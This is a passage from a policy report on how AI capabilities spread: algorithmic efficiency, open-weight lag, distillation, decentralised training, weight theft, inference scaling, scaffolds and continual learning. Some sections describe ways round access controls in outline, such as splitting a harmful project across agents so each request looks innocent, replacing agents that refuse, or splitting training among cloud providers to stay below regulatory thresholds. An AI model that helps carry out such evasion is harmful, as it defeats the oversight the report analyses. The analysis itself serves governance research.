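The slowest rate corresponds to a 2024 study of several hundred language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's result as a 2.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. If the computing power a dollar buys also grows 1.4-fold a year, as *Meek Models* assumes, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year and the wait is 3.4 years. Other figures are close to this. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security,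 a think tank, that the cost of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. To estimate how much extra compute alone raises the score, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where each family shares a training recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, but the individual families gave estimates of 5, 4 and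 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no progress) to 50.

A rate of 16 is therefore a little below what Ho and colleagues got from their third family, LLaMA 3.1, which they trust less than the other two. A rate of 60 is just above the top of their range. I would not dismiss either rate, but the evidence for the slower rates is stronger.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while Ho and colleagues used test scores, which also reflect later stages of training. The rate also depends on which models are included, and it rose from six to nine when Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones. They left out distilled models, although distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points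 out that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than it produces new ones. If so, a rate measured at the frontier understates progress for a developer who only wants to reproduce existing abilities.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

All these rates depend on the assumption that a better algorithm helps small and large developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by removing recent innovations from a small language model, one at a time and together, and measuring how much extra compute it needed. In total, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total was less than 100, far below 22,000.

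Much of the difference seems to come from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all innovations, most of it from two changes that matter more at larger scale. A developer working with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from these innovations over the whole period, less than from cheaper hardware.

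*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar results. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a 165-million-parameter model by a factor of 3.5, whereas published estimates of the transformer's savings at large scale range from 10- to 50-fold. A rich laboratory benefits more from innovations that depend on scale and is also more likely to discover them, because an idea that works only at scale can look useless in a small experiment.

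Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and the 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation over about six orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a less fundamental reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers were scaling up. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for savings at smaller scales instead.

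The finding also matters less for a $10 million imitator than for a student. At the price assumed in *Meek Models*, $10 million buys about 10^24 FLOP, well above the 2023 level at which the transformer's gains were already very large. Such a developer would miss only innovations that need larger budgets. The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how far a mid-sized budget can go. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours on chips weakened to comply with export rules, compared with 30.8 million hours on stronger chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

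### How far behind open-weight models are

The measured lag is much shorter than the years in the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A lag of this kind is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Epoch's general capability index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which can place two models on the same scale even if they were given different tests. But a single score does not show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found, for instance, that Anthropic's models did better at programming than their overall scores predicted and worse at a test involving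 images. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one overall and remain well behind in the ability that worries governments. The institute's figure avoids this problem for cybersecurity but does not cover biology.

Test scores also don't capture all the capabilities developers have. A lag measured from the date a model goes on sale leaves out the time when only its developer could use it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without ever releasing it to the public. Tests also often leave out the complications of real work, so models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker.

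Even a generous correction would not lengthen the lag from four months to four years. The table describes a developer that waits until the cost has fallen to a hundredth, and the companies behind the best open-weight models don't have to wait that long. At the sixfold rate, a $1 billion training run would still cost $550 million after four months. A developer with $10 million could catch up in that time through efficiency alone only if costs fell a millionfold a year. So a short lag is mainly evidence that other well-funded developers are close behind the leader and that some of them publish their weights.

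The leading companies are close to each other in capability. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, within about 0.2 points on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the gap between the first and tenth models was equal to four to five months of progress. If any company in such a group publishes its weights, open-weight models will trail the frontier by only months, however expensive training remains. This is a problem for access control because the first condition, that few actors can build the system, can hold while the ability still reaches everyone.

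Downloading a model doesn't quite give someone the leading developer's capability. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that running a large model for many users takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford. This limits the scale of misuse more than it limits a single determined attacker, who may need only one copy.

### Whether developers will go on publishing weights

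In October 2026, the Center for a New American Security raised the question of whether companies will keep publishing model weights in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* The commercial reasons for publishing could easily weaken. Kembery wrote in 2024 that giving away a model that cost billions would be "financial suicide", or at least a large gift to competitors. Open models have since followed the leading ones after only short lags, which suggests that he overstated the point. A company that is behind can use free weights to win developers over from the leader, and a company that earns its money elsewhere may not need to sell access at all. But a follower that catches up has less reason to publish its weights, and each new generation costs more to give away.

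If the best-funded publishers stopped releasing weights, the weights already online would stay there, and people could keep improving them. New abilities would spread more slowly, because anyone without a large budget would have to wait for costs to fall, which takes one to four years in the table, or rely on developers with less money. Developers as a group would regain control, but no single developer would control an ability, because its rivals would still have equal models.

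### Distillation

When a developer offers its model to customers, those customers can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. They do not get the weights, but they avoid much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, particularly for problems that the stronger model solves step by step.

Kembery reports that Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and that on some tests they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Developers also distil their own large models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Because distillation is common practice, a provider can't simply assume that every customer who collects outputs is stealing.

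Leading laboratories published reports in 2026 of outsiders distilling their models. A laboratory is well placed to detect suspicious accounts and count their requests. It is much less able to tell how much copying improved the imitator's model, because it can't see how that model would have performed without the copied answers. It also has a commercial interest in attributing a rival's success to copying.

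Distillation is a limited way to catch up. The imitator needs a capable model of its own to train, can't copy answers that the leader's safeguards block, and has to wait until the leader offers the model to someone. The query caps that Shevlane describes can slow distillation, but the only complete protection is to sell no access to the model, which also denies the public its benefits. Distillation is thus the clearest threat to the second condition, that a developer can keep the capability while others use it.

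### Training across many sites

Until recently, companies trained each large model in one data centre, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways of spreading the work out, which they think people too often confuse.

In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres. It usually places a copy of the model at each site, trains the copies separately on different data for a while, and then combines their changes. Companies do this mainly because of electricity. The largest runs in mid-2025 already needed well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and forecasts put the figure at five gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one building. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. This helps the largest companies,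 which remain easy to identify, keep growing, but it does not spread capabilities.

In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute computers over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. Newer methods make this possible by combining the changes from each computer's copy of the model far less often, which cuts communication by a factor of up to about 500. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model by the start-up Prime Intellect, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. By mid-2025 the largest models that such projects had trained from scratch had about 10 billion parameters, and they did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size. All the projects still relied on some central coordination.

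Volunteers have pooled their computers on a large scale before. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But simulating proteins divides into independent pieces much more easily than training a model does, so that number is weak evidence of how large a model volunteers could train. Home computers also lack the very fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

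Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any method volunteers invent. They worry about oversight, because no company would be in charge of a truly decentralised run and so nobody could be ordered to stop it. Someone could also use the same methods to split a large run among several cloud providers, keeping each part below the size at which regulators take notice. For now, decentralised training plays a minor part in spreading capabilities. It would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights, because volunteers could then be the main source of new open models.

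### Weight theft

Only theft can reduce the lag to zero. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities the developer has not released. Pilz and colleagues count industrial espionage among the factors that influence who has which capabilities. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so only one more actor would have it, whereas a thief who posts it online gives it to everyone at once. Published lags would not reflect a secret theft, so they are not evidence that none has happened.

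### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

Over the next few years, the lag will probably depend most on the gap between the leader and the best-funded developer that still publishes its weights. That gap could grow if developers that publish their weights stop doing so or fall behind. Leaders would pull away if training budgets kept rising and only a few companies could pay, particularly if the best new methods worked only at the largest scale. They would also pull away if they kept those methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues point out that followers eventually catch up as long as some progress remains shared, but with very little sharing this could take a very long time.

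AI that does AI research could slow or speed the spread of capabilities. If a leader used such systems to secretly improve its own algorithms, it might get years ahead of its rivals within months. But according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, if algorithms need scale to work, even a sudden leap in their quality yields limited gains until the developer has enough compute to use them. The leader could also lose its advantage unusually easily, because an algorithm can be short enough for one employee to remember, and a rival with a large data centre could use it at once.

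A lag that had grown would shrink again if leaders reached a performance ceiling or could no longer afford to raise their spending, because followers would be catching up to a level that had stopped rising. An algorithm that needed far less computation would shorten the lag more drastically, since the whole table is based on a first run that costs a billion dollars. But if more of a system's ability came from the computation used to run it, a downloaded file would be less useful to people without much hardware.

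Transformative AI could therefore be easier or harder to contain than the models of 2026. It would be hardest to contain if it became dangerous at a fixed level of capability and a close competitor published its weights, in which case the first developer would have months before others had the same abilities. If no close competitor published its weights, theft was rare and training costs fell three- to sixfold a year, it would take roughly two and a half to four years for the cost of a $1 billion training run to fall to $10 million.

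## Capability gained through computation, tools and software after training

The wait of two and a half to four years for an affordable training run matters only to someone who needs to train a better model. An existing model can often solve harder problems without further training if it runs for longer, if the software around it supplies tools and memory, or if it works with information that its developer never had. People who could never afford to train a leading model may therefore get some of its abilities from a weaker one.

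### The pretraining frontier

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In post-training, developers refine it with examples, feedback, and trial and error. For several years, most progress came from making pretraining bigger.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what would happen if enlarging pretraining stopped making models more capable. His "pretraining frontier" is the highest general ability developers can reach by enlarging pretraining alone, given their resources. He thought text would be the scarce resource, because extra computation is fully effective only with extra data. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Press reports also described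 disappointing results from the latest large training runs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Caputo considered two outcomes in detail. If newer methods improved only a few abilities, such as programming, general progress would slow and other companies would soon catch up with the leaders. The leaders would need fewer chips, chip prices would fall, and the industry might shift from a few giants to many competitors. Alternatively, companies might find something new to scale up, such as the computation used to run models, training data written by models, or automated research. The richest companies would then keep their advantage.

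By late 2026, the return to scale looked closer to the truth. The ten best models of late 2025 were only months apart, and open-weight models were close behind. But the leading developers kept improving their models as others caught up, and their demand for chips did not fall. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Post-training has also come to use a lot of computation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computation for trial-and-error training of Grok 4 as for pretraining.

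Pretraining still matters, at least for developers trying to catch up with the leaders. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on one of its open-weight models, reports that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributes this to its smaller training budget. DeepSeek planned to address the gap with more pretraining.

### Inference, systems and asset gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. These include inference gain, which comes from using more computation each time the model runs. Systems gain comes from what people add to the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, extra training for a narrow purpose, or other models to work with. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not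 have.

All of these gains weaken the third condition for access control, that users get the same system testers examined before release. A developer tests its model with a limited budget and its own tools and data. After release, many other people try combinations the developer did not think of. Inference and systems gains cost far less than pretraining, so they also weaken the first condition, that few actors can build the system.

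Asset gain is the hardest to measure. Goemans and colleagues' examples of assets include undisclosed software flaws, data on unpublished pathogens, and government expertise in nuclear physics. A model that gives a novice little help with a weapon might help a government laboratory a great deal once it can read the laboratory's classified files. Testers can't check this without seeing the files. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. That result makes large asset gains plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect of secret data.

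Few actors hold such assets, so asset gain probably does the least damage to access control. If the model is hosted, the holder also needs the developer's permission to use it. But the problem extends beyond governments. A drug company that uses GPT-Rosalind with its own unpublished experiments has a combination that OpenAI cannot have tested.

### How a weaker model can match a stronger one

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes computation. A model therefore does far more computation when it reasons through a problem in 20,000 tokens than when it answers in 200. Researchers call this use of longer reasoning sequential scaling. It lets the model check its work and correct mistakes, which suits problems with many dependent steps, but the model may persist with a bad approach. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and software chooses among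 them by majority vote or by testing each answer.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or 92% for 50 attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the model never finds the solution, and without a reliable check nobody can tell which of the attempts to trust. Mathematics and programming benefit most because their answers are often easy to check. Some attacks on software are also easy to check, since an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works.

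*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of scaling. In the main tests, the model first makes 16 attempts at a problem. The software then picks four of them at random and prompts the model to use them to write a better solution. It repeats this step 16 times to produce a new set of 16. After ten rounds, it picks one solution at random as the answer. The method needs no outside checker, and even a failed attempt can contribute a correct intermediate step.

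The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, from 44% to 73% on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A majority vote over an equal number of attempts reached 68%, so a much simpler method gave most of the gain. With the full method, the small model matched, and on some tests beat, two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

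Those larger models ran without the method, but it would probably have helped them too, since it improved the other models that Venkatraman and colleagues tested. The gains also varied by task. The small model rose from 50% to 57% on programming problems and from 42% to 47% on graduate-level questions that require factual knowledge, where a majority vote scored slightly higher. Extra computation can help a model use what it knows but can't supply facts it never learned.

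DeepSeek's results show a similar pattern in a much stronger model. To keep running costs down, DeepSeek trained the standard V3.2 to limit the length of its reasoning, but it relaxed that limit for a variant called Speciale. The table compares both with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, and gives the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2 Speciale |
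|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 95.0% (15,000) | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 97.5% (16,000) | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 83.3% (18,000) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 90.7% (13,000) | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.9% (8,000) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
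| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7% (15,000) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Goemans and colleagues write that DeepSeek's V3.2 outperformed the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, but this is true only of the Speciale version, and only in mathematics. On the science questions, Speciale used twice as many tokens as Gemini and still scored six points lower. DeepSeek also trained Speciale differently from the standard model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running a finished model for longer.

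### A trade between training and inference

Relying on a 2023 study by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 3 to 10. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. That increase is four tenfold steps. At the low end of the range, each step is worth 3 times as much pretraining, so the smaller model would match one trained with 81 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the high end, each step is worth 10 times as much, so it would match one trained with 10^28 FLOP. Ord's figure lies between the two and implies a factor of about 5.6 per step.

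At the training price used earlier, $10 million for 10^24 FLOP, the larger model would cost $10 billion to train. Suppose the smaller model normally charges one cent per answer and the larger one 30 cents. With 10,000 times more inference, an answer from the smaller model costs $100. Someone who needs 1,000 answers to hard questions would then pay $100,000 to run the smaller model, plus $10 million to train it unless somebody has published the weights. But each answer costs $99.70 more than one from the larger model, so after about 100 million answers the extra running costs equal the savings on training.

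An attacker with a few hard problems can therefore afford heavy inference, while a company with millions of customers cannot. The example assumes favorable conditions for the attacker, since the gains may well level off before a 10,000-fold increase. Even a much smaller gain would be a problem for regulators, because the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and the smaller model would stay well below that threshold.

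### Who controls access when answers are expensive

If the best performance requires a great deal of inference, weights are less useful without the hardware to run them. A developer can use the chips that trained a frontier model to run many copies of it at once, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the number in the millions. Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many. Anyone who stole the weights, or downloaded open ones, would still have to pay for that computation to sell the model as a service or replace a workforce with it. The company with the data centres therefore keeps some of the control it would otherwise lose when its weights leak.

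Like any hardware barrier, this limits large-scale use more than it limits a single attack. Ord's example is a group that wants information for making chemical or biological weapons. Such a group needs very good answers to a few questions, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of his report, predicted that rapid inference scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. The later version predicts that it would only "somewhat lower" their importance. That caution seems justified, because the dangers that most worry governments often require few answers.

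Hardware owners might also be hard to supervise. Chips that train a model together work best in the same data centre, but inference can be spread across many sites and companies. Ord expects this to make export controls on chips and identity checks on cloud customers less effective. An attacker turned away by one cloud provider could go to another, and could split the work between several.

Expensive inference would also become cheaper if developers could train its benefits into the weights. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It started with an untrained neural network and used it to guide a search through possible moves, which produced better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and repeated the process many times. With search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, far above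 the low 3,000s of the best human players. The network alone reached 3,055, which is professional strength.

If this worked for language models, a developer could spend heavily on inference during training and produce a model that was both capable and cheap to run. Its weights would then be well worth stealing again. Ord doesn't claim that it will work. Progress might soon level off, or come only in fields such as mathematics where answers are easy to check.

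The cost of inference also affects when AI becomes transformative. Ord thinks the first systems with human-level ability might cost more to run than people cost to employ. Such a system would fail Karnofsky's test of doing most jobs at about the cost of human workers, even if it could do all of them. It could still pass his test of doing everything that human scientists do to develop a transformative technology, because that test has no cost limit. For a while, then, governments and rich companies might be able to use AI for research that few others could afford, even if its weights were public.

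### Scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is software that turns this text into actions. It sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use one, the scaffold runs the tool, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. It may also store notes, delete older text when the record grows too long, or pass part of the task to another model.

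Big Sleep, which Google presented in 2024, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. With a debugger, a model can run a program on an unusual input and observe what goes wrong, instead of guessing from the code alone whether a suspicious passage is dangerous.

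A model developer built Big Sleep, but outsiders have since built their own systems for finding software flaws. Goemans and colleagues also mention a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. A good scaffold takes expertise and experiments to build, but others can copy it without either. A developer may therefore be unable to stop methods for getting more capability from its model from spreading, even if it keeps the weights secret.

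Even a crude scaffold can make a large difference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports results on BrowseComp, a test in which the model searches the web for facts that are hard to find. The model can take in only 128,000 tokens at once, and more than a fifth of the test cases exceeded that limit. It scored 51.4% without help and 67.6% when the software deleted the record of earlier searches whenever the text got too long. Part of this improvement came from using more computation at inference, because the deletions let the model take more steps.

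GPT-6 Astra is a more dramatic example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles that people find easy, published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), both dated 3 September. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all solvable by people. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the scaffold it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what stays in the model's context.

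A test score measures a model together with its harness. Someone who saw only the Standard result would have thought more than a third of the test was beyond Astra, when almost none of it was. If a test of dangerous abilities underestimated a model this badly, the developer might release it with safeguards that were far too weak.

But OpenAI designed the features itself, so this isn't a case of outsiders discovering an ability that the developer had missed. The foundation also didn't try the features on a much weaker model, so the result does not show that a good scaffold can replace a good model. The history of the test suggests that it can't. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Newer models raised the comparable score by 62 points in six months, and OpenAI's features added another 37.

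### General ability that belongs to no single model

If a scaffold can make several limited models work together, they might achieve what none could alone. Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to arise this way than in one all-purpose agent. In his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, each service would do a limited task, and their combined capability would come from coordination. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly say that many separate services could bring about radical change.

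In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into what they call patchwork AGI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. A patchwork AGI would consist of agents that each fall short of this but have complementary skills. For example, to write a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results.

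They expect this mainly for economic reasons. A leading model is needlessly expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents wherever those are good enough. Common communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for these agents to find and use one another. General ability might then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. The agents might not even need a coordinator, because they could buy skills from each other directly.

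This remains a hypothesis, and one of the observations behind it is now dated. Tomašev and colleagues describe individual models as patchy, and note that most could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In 2026 METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models improve, there is less need to assemble a patchwork to gain ability. The cost argument is less affected, because a specialised agent may still be the cheapest way to do a routine job.

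Controlling access to such a collection would be difficult because no one would own all of it. A company that hosted the coordinating software could vet customers and refuse requests, much as a model developer can now, but the software could also be a published scaffold that anyone can run. Each agent's provider would see only a fragment of the work. In the financial example, the provider of the third agent sees a request to copy numbers out of a document. Someone could divide a harmful project in the same way, so that each request looked innocent, and could replace any agent that refused. Access controls would still work mainly where a project needed something scarce, such as a specialised laboratory or a skill that only one company's model had.

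Testing before release would also be much less useful, because a patchwork AGI would have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise it at first. They suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a collection of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the agents would have to communicate. Overseers can record and restrict messages much more easily than they can interpret the inside of a neural network. This would require a supervised market, separate from the open internet, with every agent registered to a legal owner. They acknowledge two serious problems. The market would be valuable only if its agents could affect the outside world, and every way of doing so is also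 a possible leak. Safety checks would also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors might undercut careful ones. In addition, people who ran downloaded models on their own machines would not need to enter the market, so supervision might work well for ordinary businesses but miss the people access control is supposed to stop.

### Does the base model still set the ceiling?

One objection is that tools and extra computation can only bring out what the base model is capable of, so they don't change much. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that many of the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

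There is good evidence for such a ceiling. Venkatraman and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen solution was correct and how often the whole set contained at least one correct solution. Over successive rounds, the first rate rose towards the second, which acted as an upper limit. On the mathematics tests this limit stayed fairly stable, so the method mostly spread correct answers that the model had already found at least once. How much a model benefits from extra inference also depends on its training. After ordinary trial-and-error training, the small Qwen model did worse with their method than the original model did on four of five tests. When they also trained it to combine several solutions, it beat the original on four of the five.

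Goemans and colleagues reply that a limit on the most capable systems doesn't prevent weaker ones from improving. This resembles the access effect of cheaper training, and it matters most for abilities that are dangerous once they reach a fixed level. The reply is less persuasive where success depends on outperforming an opponent, because the leader can also use more inference and better scaffolds. Venkatraman and colleagues' method raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, from 38% to 59%.

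Ord estimates that 100 times more inference is equivalent to 9 to 100 times more pretraining. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Together, these figures suggest that the extra inference is equivalent to roughly 10 to 21 months of the leader's progress. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four to seven months. Someone willing to wait for an open-weight model to do the extra inference could therefore match what the best closed models do in ordinary use, on problems that suit heavy inference. The gain would be much smaller on problems that depend on knowledge.

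Much of the rise in the floor of widely available capability comes from developers publishing the weights of better base models. That is diffusion, not a gain from computation, tools or software added after training. Extra inference and better scaffolds make a given ability widely available sooner. They would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights, since outsiders would then have few other ways to improve on the models they already had. A developer that restricts an ability to give defenders a head start should therefore ask how soon an open-weight model could reproduce it with 100 times the usual computation. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag mostly compare models in ordinary use, so they probably overstate how long that would take.

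## Systems that keep learning after release

Extra inference and better scaffolds can improve a system's performance without changing its weights. A system whose weights changed during use could gain abilities or lose safeguards after testing. Researchers call learning after release continual learning, and it most directly affects the third condition for access control, that users get the same system that testers examined.

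### Why most models stop learning at release

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. When a user corrects a chatbot, its weights do not change. The developer may later use such feedback to train a new version, but can test that version before releasing it.

The main technical reason for freezing a model's weights is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. The same weights serve many skills. Training on new material adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on that material, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what those weights did before. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited capacity has to lose something to make room. Retraining on the old and new data together works, but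 it is too expensive to do often.

Freezing a model's weights also has a commercial advantage. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and customers' own tests refer to one set of weights, so they stop describing the product once those weights change.

### Four ways to learn in use

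| Method | Where the new learning sits | How long it lasts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | In the text the model is working on | Until the session ends | Common in products |
| External memory | In notes or documents the model can look up | Until someone deletes them | Common in products |
| Periodic retraining on usage data | In the weights of a new version | Until a later version replaces it | In products, as separate releases |
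| Weight updates during use | In the weights of the running copy | Until later learning overwrites it | Research, apart from narrow uses |

One narrow use is factory inspection. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from the company MVTec that adapts image-recognition software to changes on a production line.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count long context and external memory as continual learning, because a chatbot with memory can treat two users differently with identical weights. Fazl Barez excludes both in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Someone can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.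 Barez's distinction therefore matters a great deal for recall, though the broader definition is more useful for testing, since long conversations can already weaken the safeguards of current models.

A transformative system may not need to change its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on successive tasks. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Trial-and-error training of the weights worked best when facts had changed, but unreliable feedback easily disrupted it. An AI scientist might therefore be able to keep some of what it learned in good notes but need new weights for the rest.

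### Google's sleep method

Researchers at Google have been working on weight updates for several years. In a transformer, the attention mechanism handles the text in front of the model, while other layers, called feedforward layers, hold what it learned in training. *Nested Learning* treats these as two extremes, since attention adapts to every token and the feedforward layers never change after training. It puts a chain of memory blocks between them, each with its own rate of change. A block with interval *C* adds up its corrections over *C* tokens and then applies them all at once:

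*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − Σ *η*(*t*) *g*(*t*)

Here *θ* is the block's weights, *g*(*t*) is the correction for token *t*, and *η*(*t*) sets how strongly to apply it. Fast blocks learn and forget quickly, while slow blocks retain information for longer.

The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and had versions of it learn to translate two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on context alone lost most of what it had learned. Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the context-only model did when it learned each language separately. But the version of Hope without standard attention was much worse than an ordinary transformer at finding one line among many in a text of 16,000 tokens, scoring 14.8% against 61.4%. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

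*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds a two-stage phase in which the model takes in little or no new material. In the consolidation stage, the software unlocks unused weights in a slower block, then trains the enlarged model to imitate its smaller, earlier version, which still has the new material in its fast memory. This gives the new knowledge its own weights, so it is less likely to overwrite old knowledge. In the "dreaming" stage, the model writes its own practice material, partly by combining sections of the network that would not normally work together, and trains on the most useful samples.

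One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied when those passages were not in its prompt. SEAL, an earlier method, also has the model write its own training data.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
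| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

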